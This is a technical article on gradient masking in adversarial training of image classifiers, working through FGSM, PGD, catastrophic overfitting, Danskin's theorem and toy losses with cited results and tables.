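# Gradient masking in sign-based adversarial training and in non-differentiable defences

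## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and masked gradients

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have proposed many defences over the past decade, but a good number of them only disrupted the gradients that the usual attacks follow. The attacks failed and the model looked safe, but the adversarial examples still existed. Researchers call this gradient masking. It occurs unintentionally in models trained against attacks that take little compute, and also in defences that put a non-differentiable step, such as rounding the pixel values, in front of an ordinary model.

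### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and changed each pixel value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record. An image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon, with high confidence.

Goodfellow (2018) remarked in lecture slides that the term "adversarial example" has no standard definition, and preferred a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Work on defences mostly needs a narrower definition, because a defender has to know what counts as a success. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the changed input be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the model label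 it incorrectly.

Let $x$ be the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and keeps the result close to $x$ by changing no pixel value by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often use a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

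Training and attacks use different gradients of the same loss. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$, and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, to change the image so that the loss rises. The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

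Computing the input gradient requires access to the model. A white-box attacker has access to the architecture and all the parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a black-box attack that uses a substitute model. The team started with 100 images of handwritten digits, labelled them using a target model that the company MetaMind hosted online, and trained the substitute on those labels. They then made new images by stepping the old ones in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive, labelled these using the target too, and trained the substitute again. After six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images. The substitute classified only 81% of test digits correctly, which is poor for this task, but adversarial examples computed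 on it fooled the target up to 84% of the time at perturbation sizes that the team judged hard for people to notice. An attack computed on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack, and it needs no gradient from its target.

### One step or many

The cheapest white-box attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in the panda paper:

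$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Each pixel value moves by the full budget, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative, regardless of the entry's size.

Throwing away the sizes may look wasteful, but it is the right answer to a simplified problem. Suppose the loss is close to a straight slope within the budget. Writing $g$ for the input gradient,

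$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible with each $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The pixels do not compete for a shared allowance, so the attacker can treat each term separately, and $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The predicted rise in the loss is then $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. (Under a different limit, say one on the total squared change, the pixels would compete and the best step would follow the gradient itself. The sign comes from the shape of the budget.)

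For a three-pixel image $x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.95)$ with input gradient $g = (0.80, -0.10, 0.02)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient signs are $(+1, -1, +1)$, so FGSM gives $(0.60, 0.10, 1.05)$. The last value is outside the valid range. Implementations clip it, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, which leaves $(0.60, 0.10, 1.00)$. The predicted rise in the loss is $0.080 + 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.091$. An attacker who instead scaled the gradient until its largest entry equalled $\varepsilon$ would move the pixels by $(0.1, -0.0125, 0.0025)$ and expect a rise of about 0.081.

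The difference is small with three pixels but large with thousands, because the contributions of the entries add up. If $g$ has $n$ entries of average size $m$, the predicted rise is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist.

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a fixed curve. The loss always rises as that sum moves in one direction, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the budget even though it assumes a straight slope. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

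Deep networks have curved losses, and a step that is best for the slope at $x$ may be a bad one by the time it has covered the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the nearest permitted value. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. This form of PGD also takes the sign of the gradient at every step.

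### Training against an attack

Adversarial training is the obvious response: train the model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, until it classifies them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

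The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters, to make this loss as low as possible on average over the data. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget fools the model on that image, whatever method an attacker uses.

Finding the exact maximum is generally infeasible for a large network, so adversarial training uses the output of an attack instead. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current parameters, then takes one training step on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. FGSM requires one extra gradient computation per batch, while PGD requires one for every attack step. How well this approximates the maximum depends on the attack, and the evidence for PGD is fairly encouraging. When Mądry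 and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. A rare, much worse perturbation could still exist within the budget.

Whatever the attack, its output can never exceed the maximum:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{attack}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Adversarial training minimises only the loss on the examples that its attack finds. This loss can fall because the worst-case loss has fallen, in which case the model has become more robust, or because the attack has become worse at finding the maximum loss.

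Early results did not separate robustness from gradient masking very well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of digits, and its error rate on new FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was 19.6% on examples computed on the original network, so masking alone can hardly explain the gain, but those were also one-step examples. A little over two years later, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) reported in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that models trained on one-step examples usually resist new examples of the same kind, but that iterative attacks, which take more computation, usually fool them.

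### Masked gradients

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in a later version of their 2016 manuscript on black-box attacks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2017, so citations give either year. They used the term for defences that make a model's output very smooth in a small neighbourhood of the training images and so shrink the gradients there.

Papernot and colleagues' clearest case of gradient masking was defensive distillation, in which a trainer fits a second model to the probabilities that a first model outputs. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled model, but examples made with FGSM on an undefended substitute fooled the distilled model at every distillation setting they tried, so it was still vulnerable. They also tested adversarial training with FGSM. A model trained with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ misclassified up to 71% of the transferred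 examples, while the attack no longer worked on a model trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They concluded that training against larger perturbations gives real protection, but figures further down suggest that this was too optimistic for one-step training.

A staircase makes the difference between masking and robustness easy to see. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, takes an ordinary undefended network $g$ and puts a rounding function in front of it:

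$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c},$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up to the next whole number and $c$ sets how many steps there are between 0 and 1. With $c = 255$ the network sees practically the same picture as before. Its loss, though, is now flat on every step and jumps at the edges, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a point picked at random has no chance of landing on one.

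Suppose the input is a single pixel with value 0.42, the network $g$ gives the wrong label to anything above 0.55, the budget is 0.15, and $c = 10$. The rounding function rounds 0.42 up to 0.5, which $g$ labels correctly. The input gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and FGSM returns the pixel unchanged. PGD stays wherever it starts. An evaluator who ran only these attacks might report that the model is robust. But 0.57 is within the budget, rounds up to 0.6, and gets the wrong label. An attacker can find it by computing the gradient of $g$ without the rounding function, or by trying a few values.

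In a robust model, the boundary would have moved, for example to 0.70, and no value between 0.27 and 0.57 would get the wrong label. The staircase instead made the model slightly less robust, because every value above 0.50 now gets the wrong label.

The meaning of "gradient masking" has widened since 2016 beyond zero gradients, which are the simplest case. Goodfellow's paper on the staircase also includes gradients that point in the wrong direction or are too noisy to follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This wider sense matters for adversarial training because a masked model may have quite large gradients.

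Masking can be designed into a defence or learned during training. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose construction necessarily breaks the gradient, by shattering it, randomising it or making it vanish or explode. They contrast these with models that learn in training to make gradients point the wrong way. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described masking as a defence that learning algorithms find fairly easily when trained to defend themselves without being told how. FGSM training has no removable component like the staircase, which is there by design.

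### When one-step training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse during one-step adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. In ordinary robust overfitting, by contrast, accuracy under attack declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

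*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) found one such model and tested it alongside others on CIFAR-10. The figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly. Training and attacks both used a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
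| PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| FGSM, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| FGSM, after collapse | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The collapsed model is by far the best of the four against FGSM, but against PGD it is as defenceless as the model with no adversarial training. The third row matters as much as the fourth because FGSM training with the same budget can also end close to PGD training, with a fraction of the computation. Gomes found the method extremely unstable at this budget. At 16/255 the FGSM-trained model scored 88.5% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so a larger perturbation budget in training did not solve the problem here, whatever its effect on Papernot's digits.

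One-step training still attracts interest because it saves computation, but *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes fast methods as still susceptible to the collapse. The sign function was an early suspected cause. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on FGSM examples cannot account for how the attack will change with the parameters. However, PGD uses the same function at every step, and the PGD-trained model in the table shows no such gap. The sign also gives a one-step attacker the strongest perturbation available when the loss is nearly linear, which is useful for training. The question is therefore whether the sign function causes the masking in one-step training, has no effect on it, or helps prevent it.

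## The view that the sign function hides the attacker's response from training

The suspicion that the sign function harms training goes back to a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues about its derivative. An FGSM attack computes its perturbation from the model's own gradient, so a training step that changes the model's parameters can also change the next perturbation. Because the sign function has no useful derivative, gradient descent does not account for this change. It treats the current perturbation as fixed when lowering the loss, so the model cannot "anticipate how the adversary will react to changes in the parameters".

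The mathematics behind the remark is correct, but it is much less clear that it explains masking. If anything, the accompanying experiment is evidence against that explanation.

### Training with FGSM and with smoother attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an average of the ordinary loss and the FGSM loss:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

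They set $\alpha = 0.5$ as a first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They trained a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The training data came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Their main interest was regularisation, meaning whether adversarial training lowers the error on ordinary test images. The error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network, which had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, averaged 0.782% with it. The new network also resisted most FGSM examples, both those computed on it and those transferred from the original network. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the new one, so the new network's gradients still led to perturbations that worked on another network. A network trained with $\pm\varepsilon$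 added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried two attacks whose perturbations change smoothly with the model's parameters, so that gradient descent can take the attacker's response into account. One rotated the image, treated as a vector of pixel values, slightly towards the gradient, and the other added a scaled copy of the gradient. Both regularised far less well than FGSM, although they should have been better for training if the missing derivative did much harm. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that these examples may be easier for the model to learn to resist.

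The guess is plausible for the scaled gradient. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, and one gradient entry has size 1 while all the others have size 0.1. FGSM moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, which gives a predicted rise in the loss of $79.3\varepsilon$. If the attacker instead scales the gradient so that its largest entry has size $\varepsilon$, the other pixels move by only $0.1\varepsilon$, and the predicted rise is about $8.8\varepsilon$, one ninth as large.

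The attacker could multiply the gradient by a larger number and clip whatever exceeds the budget. This makes the attack stronger, but a clipped pixel stays at $\pm\varepsilon$ when the parameters change a little, so its derivative is zero again. With a large enough multiplier, every pixel reaches the limit and the attack becomes FGSM. An attack that uses the whole per-pixel budget on every pixel therefore has a derivative of zero. This makes it hard to change how much of the budget an attack uses without also changing its derivative, and the 2014 comparison changed both.

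Other results suggest that an attack can be effective without the sign. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sign with a scaled gradient in several iterative attacks, which then fooled models more often on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These attacks took many steps, clipped the result, and used a scale that was either tuned by hand or chosen for each image by a trained network, so they were much stronger than a single scaled step.

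*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gives a closer comparison for regularisation. Its MNIST network had a test error of 1.11% without adversarial training, 0.79% with sign-based perturbations, and 0.71% with perturbations along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed overall length. The advantage that Goodfellow and colleagues found for the sign in 2014 may therefore have come from how they scaled the alternative. They did not report the scale, or any figures for the smoother attacks. They also compared the attacks by their regularising effect, not by robustness.

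### The direct term and the response term

Leave out the label and write the FGSM part of the training loss as a function of the parameters alone:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta,\, x + \delta(\theta)).$$

The parameters appear twice. They determine how the model classifies the perturbed image, and through the attack they also determine which perturbed image the model receives. For a single parameter $\theta$, the chain rule gives one term for each role:

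$$\frac{d\tilde L}{d\theta} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}(\theta,\, x+\delta)}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}(\theta,\, x+\delta)\,\frac{d\delta_i}{d\theta}}_{\text{response term}} .$$

A trainer who treats the perturbed image as ordinary data computes only the direct term. The response term contains $d\delta/d\theta$, the attacker's response, which some later papers call the implicit gradient. The response term measures how much the loss changes because the perturbation $\delta$ changes with $\theta$.

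For FGSM, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i(\theta))$, where $g_i$ is the input gradient's entry for pixel $i$ at the original image. Suppose $g_i = 0.03$ and a small training step changes it to 0.02. The sign is still $+1$, so the pixel still moves by $\varepsilon$. Thus $d\delta_i/d\theta = 0$ wherever $g_i$ is not zero, and the response term is zero for almost every setting of the parameters. Differentiating through the whole attack therefore gives the same gradient as treating the perturbation as a constant.

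The attack's zero derivative comes as much from the budget as from FGSM. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) studies the best possible attack as a function of the parameters. The allowed perturbations form a box, and against a linear classifier the worst one is always at a corner. It stays there until one of the weights changes sign, and then it can jump the full width of the box, $2\varepsilon$, along that pixel. Even the best possible attack therefore has a derivative of zero between jumps. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead, the box becomes a ball, and the worst perturbation moves smoothly around its surface as the weights change. In a deep network, the worst perturbation may also be inside the box or ball, where it can move smoothly.

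### Jumps and kinks

A zero derivative would be harmless if the perturbation really never changed. But FGSM's perturbation does change, all at once, whenever an entry of the input gradient passes through zero. Say that $g_i$ goes from slightly negative to slightly positive while every other entry keeps its sign. Pixel $i$ then moves from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$, and the FGSM loss jumps by approximately

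$$2\varepsilon^2 \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

$H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ moves. At the original image the slope for pixel $i$ is zero, so moving that pixel alone barely changes the loss. But FGSM also moves all the other pixels, and the slope for pixel $i$ may be quite large at the perturbed image. The jump comes from this interaction between pixels, plus higher-order terms that the formula omits. If the loss is linear in the pixels, every $H_{ij}$ is zero and there is no jump.

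Over a training step, then, the FGSM loss changes in two ways:

$$\text{change in FGSM loss} \;=\; \text{accumulated direct term} \;+\; \text{sum of the jumps}.$$

The direction of a gradient descent step depends only on the direct term, so any jumps the step causes are accidental. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and one step may flip the sign of the loss gradient at many of them, so even if each jump is small, their sum may not be small.

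The worst-case loss changes continuously as the parameters move. Suppose that, for each fixed perturbation, the loss changes by at most $C$ times the distance that the parameters move. The maximum over all perturbations then obeys the same bound, because the loss cannot rise or fall faster at any perturbation. The gradient of the worst-case loss can still change abruptly when a different perturbation becomes the worst. Kanai and colleagues restate from earlier work both the bound on the worst-case loss and a weaker bound on its gradient, which allows sudden shifts proportional to $2\varepsilon$.

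The worst-case loss therefore has kinks, as $|\theta|$ does at zero, while the FGSM loss can have breaks. A kink makes gradient descent overshoot and oscillate, but the slopes on either side still show which way is down, and smaller steps bring it closer to the minimum. The slopes on either side of a break don't indicate how large the drop between them is.

### A toy loss with one parameter

A model with one parameter $\theta$ and one input $x$ is enough to show the damage. Let

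$$L(\theta, x) = \theta x + x^2 + 0.5x^3,$$

with $x = 0$ as the original input and a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, so that the attacker may choose any value from $-1$ to $1$. The input gradient at $x = 0$ is simply $\theta$, and FGSM moves to $+1$ if $\theta$ is positive and to $-1$ if it is negative. The FGSM loss is

$$\tilde L(\theta) = \begin{cases} \theta + 1.5 & \text{if } \theta > 0,\\ 0.5 - \theta & \text{if } \theta < 0. \end{cases}$$

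The cubic term makes the loss higher on the right than on the left, so the FGSM loss drops by 1.0 as $\theta$ moves from just above zero to just below it.

For this loss, the worst perturbation is always at one end of the range, so the worst-case loss is the larger of $\theta + 1.5$ and $0.5 - \theta$. The two lines cross at $\theta = -0.5$, where the worst-case loss reaches its minimum of 1.0.

| $\theta$ | FGSM moves $x$ to | FGSM loss | Worst-case loss |
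|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| −0.3 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose we train on the FGSM loss, starting from $\theta = 0.3$ with steps of 0.2. The slope is $+1$, so gradient descent lowers $\theta$ to 0.1 and then to $-0.1$. There the FGSM perturbation changes sign and the slope becomes $-1$, so the next step raises $\theta$ back to 0.1. Training then cycles between 0.1 and $-0.1$ and never reaches $-0.5$.

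Smaller steps only tighten the cycle around zero, where the worst-case loss is about 1.5. Training enters the same cycle even if it starts from the best value, $\theta = -0.5$. The slope of the FGSM loss there is $-1$ for the attack that FGSM makes at that point, so training moves away through $-0.3$ and $-0.1$.

During the step from 0.1 to $-0.1$, the FGSM loss falls from 1.6 to 0.6. The whole drop comes from the jump, because the direct term lowers the loss by 0.1 on the way to zero and raises it by 0.1 afterwards. The worst-case loss falls only from 1.6 to 1.4, because the perturbation to $+1$ is still available. FGSM no longer finds that perturbation, which makes this a very small example of gradient masking. At $\theta = -0.1$ the input gradient is not zero, but it points left, where the loss is 0.6, and away from the loss of 1.4 on the right.

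### Logistic regression, where nothing jumps

There is one familiar model for which the sign causes none of this. Logistic regression, which the 2014 paper used for telling 3s from 7s, has the loss

$$L = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)}\big),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one per pixel, $b$ is a constant, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The input gradient is a negative number times $y\,w$, so FGSM gives $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Substituting this, and using $w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) = |w_i|$, gives

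$$\tilde L = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\big), \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The sum of the absolute weights is their L1 norm. No perturbation within the budget can raise the exponent by more than $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so FGSM attains the exact worst case. (The formula printed in 2014 also multiplies the norm by $y$, which is right only for the label $+1$. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the general form, without the constant $b$.)

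FGSM still flips pixel $i$ from one end of its range to the other when the weight $w_i$ passes through zero. But at that point the pixel has no effect on the linear model's output, so the value the attacker gives it doesn't matter. The loss therefore has a kink, from the $|w_i|$ term, but stays continuous. In a deep network, the same flip happens when the slope for a pixel is zero only at the original image, and the pixel may still have a large effect once the other pixels have changed.

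Omitting the response term doesn't change the gradient here either. Holding the perturbation fixed and differentiating the exponent with respect to $w_i$ gives $-y x_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Differentiating the closed formula, which already includes the attacker's response, gives the same expression. So gradient descent has the correct gradient of the worst-case loss even when the derivative of the sign is zero.

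Kinks can make training slow and jagged. Feng and Paudice proved that, for any perturbation size and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent with a constant step size stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible loss for that many steps. The loss also goes up again infinitely often. They also proved that, if some linear classifier can get all the perturbed training examples right, the weights still turn towards the direction that leaves the largest margin against perturbed inputs, whatever the constant step size. Training therefore still heads for the robust solution, whereas in the toy example the FGSM loss sends training away from it.

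### From a missing derivative to a masked model

Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that the sign function causes gradient masking, which their paper never mentions. Their remark about the derivative concerns only what gradient descent can take into account. They did report a related effect when they applied FGSM-style perturbations to a network's hidden layers. Networks with unbounded hidden units developed very large activations, which made a perturbation of fixed size insignificant. Training had made the attack ineffective without teaching the model much. This did not require a response term, because larger activations also lower the loss on a fixed perturbation.

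The remark explains masking only if the response term would have steered training away from masked models. There is evidence against this. The path that PGD takes from a given starting point depends on the parameters only through a list of signs, so a small enough change in the parameters leaves both the list and the final perturbation unchanged. PGD therefore has the same zero derivative as FGSM. The FGSM run that did not collapse in Gomes's comparison also had a zero derivative, so a zero derivative alone cannot explain why other FGSM runs ended in masking.

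Researchers have also left the attacker's response out of training where it exists. Virtual adversarial training uses a perturbation of fixed overall length that changes the model's output probabilities as much as possible, regardless of the correct label. This perturbation can vary smoothly with the parameters. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) tried including its derivative with respect to the parameters, but found that the derivative fluctuated too much to regularise the model effectively. When they ignored it, following Goodfellow's example, the model generalised better and its outputs were smoother around the training points. In their 2017 paper, they add that the derivative takes a lot of computation and makes the training gradient noisier.

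Goodfellow's later paper with Miyato and Dai, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), also deliberately treated the perturbation as a constant, even though it used the normalised gradient without a sign function. The paper perturbed the numerical representations of words, and rescaled them so that the model could not make the perturbation irrelevant by enlarging them. All this work aimed at better accuracy on ordinary data and did not test for masking, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, it suggests that researchers sometimes left out the derivative by choice, not because the sign function forced them to.

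The toy loss suggests a more basic objection. If we replace $\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$ with $\tanh(10\theta)$, a smooth curve that rises steeply from $-1$ to $1$ around zero, the response term becomes available. At $\theta = 0.1$ the attack moves $x$ to 0.76, the direct term is also 0.76, and the response term is about 10.5. With small enough steps, gradient descent on the full derivative takes $\theta$ to exactly zero. The input gradient is zero there, so the attack does not move and the training loss is 0. Including the attacker's response has led training to switch the attack off, while the worst-case loss is 1.5, about the same as in the cycle with the sign.

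A similar effect may have weakened the scaled-gradient attack in 2014. If Goodfellow and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a fixed number, a smaller input gradient would have produced a smaller perturbation, and the response term would have pushed training towards smaller input gradients.

In the example, gradient descent lacks information about how the attack will change, and the attack fails to find the worst perturbation. These two faults are easy to confuse, but fixing only the first left $\theta$ at zero. The attack can be fixed instead by computing the loss at $+1$ and $-1$ and choosing the higher, while training still treats the perturbation as a constant. Steps of 0.2 from $\theta = 0.3$ then lead through 0.1, $-0.1$ and $-0.3$ to $-0.5$, the most robust value. Danskin's theorem gives general conditions under which training with a perfect attack can ignore the attacker's response.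 One toy loss does not show what happens in a deep network, however, and later methods such as FAST-BAT, which puts an estimate of the response term back into training, need to be tested on real models.

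## The view that training can ignore the attacker's response if the attack is strong

Mądry and colleagues gave the now-standard reason for treating the perturbation as a constant during adversarial training. If the attack finds a perturbation that maximises the loss, the response term is zero, so training can leave it out. In their view, PGD gets close enough to the maximum for this to work in practice. PGD also uses the sign, but they chose it only because it made the step size easier to set. If they are right, FGSM training fails mainly because FGSM is a poor maximiser, not because the derivative of the sign function is missing.

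### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, gives the slope of a maximum. For a single image, write $g(\theta, \delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the loss at a fixed perturbation, and

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} g(\theta, \delta)$$

for the worst-case loss. The theorem has three conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact, which the box is, because it is bounded and includes its edges. For every fixed $\delta$, the loss must be differentiable in $\theta$. And this gradient must vary continuously as $\theta$ and $\delta$ change together.

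The worst-case loss then has a definite rate of change in every direction $h$ in which the parameters can move:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta),$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, $\delta^*$, the worst-case loss is differentiable and

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

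The right-hand side is the direct term alone, because each pixel contributes zero to the response term. That contribution is the slope of the loss for that pixel multiplied by the rate at which its perturbation changes with the parameters. If $\delta_i^*$ is strictly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the slope must be zero, since otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by changing $\delta_i^*$. If $\delta_i^*$ is at a limit and the loss would still increase beyond it, a small change in the parameters leaves $\delta_i^*$ at that limit, so the rate is zero.

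For example, suppose a loss has one parameter and one pixel, and let $g(\theta, \delta) = \theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ with $\varepsilon = 1$. When $|\theta| \le 1$, the attacker's best perturbation is $\delta^* = \theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and its slope is $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.6$, the slope is 0.6, and the direct term, $\delta^*$, is also 0.6. The attacker's perturbation changes with $\theta$ at a rate of 1, but this doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat in $\delta$ at its peak.

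FGSM's response term is also zero, but the FGSM loss can still jump when the perturbation jumps. An exact maximiser jumps only between perturbations with equal losses, so the worst-case loss stays continuous.

### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The theorem is useful only if an attack can find the maximum, or something near it. Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that it can is an experiment with 100,000 starting points, in which the final losses were similar and had no extreme outliers. In further runs, the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees.

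They then trained networks with PGD. Their MNIST network, trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with 40 steps per example, classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, their wider network, trained at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with 7 steps, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. As far as they knew in 2017, nobody had reached this accuracy against such a broad set of attacks. The figures predate AutoAttack and are now mainly of historical interest.

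The comparison with FGSM training is more relevant to masking. The same wide network, trained on FGSM examples, scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under 7-step PGD. Its accuracy fell to 53.7% on FGSM examples transferred from a network with ordinary training. So there were one-step perturbations that lowered its accuracy, but FGSM did not find them using the network's own gradients.

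This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the maximiser. PGD training also starts from a random point, which gives the network more varied perturbations, and that variety could itself help. A remark by Mądry and colleagues about small perturbation budgets supports the view better. At these budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds examples near those that PGD finds, and they considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

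### Training on an inexact maximum

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for any negative input and so has a kink at zero. They argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

The other gap is harder to close because PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem is about the global maximum. The paper restricts the attacker to a smaller region in which the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then applies inside that region, so a training step lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found.

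This is correct but weak, because the region can be tiny. If it contains only the FGSM perturbation, the same argument justifies FGSM training, which does lower the loss on FGSM examples. Whether the model becomes more robust depends on how the loss at the local maximum compares with the loss in the rest of the box, and the theorem implies nothing about that comparison.

Similar losses are also weaker evidence than they look, because training follows the parameter gradient and not the loss value. In the one-pixel example with $\theta = 0.6$, the three attacks below are all inexact:

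| Attack moves the pixel to | Loss | Share of the worst-case loss | Direct term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (exact maximum) | 0.180 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.54 | 0.178 | 99% | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.135 | 75% | 0.30 |
| 1.00 (FGSM) | 0.100 | 56% | 1.00 |

An attack that reaches 99% of the worst-case loss still gives a slope that is off by 10%. The loss is flat near a peak, so a small error in the perturbation barely changes the loss, but the direct term changes in proportion to the error. Two maxima at opposite ends of the box could have the same loss and unrelated parameter gradients.

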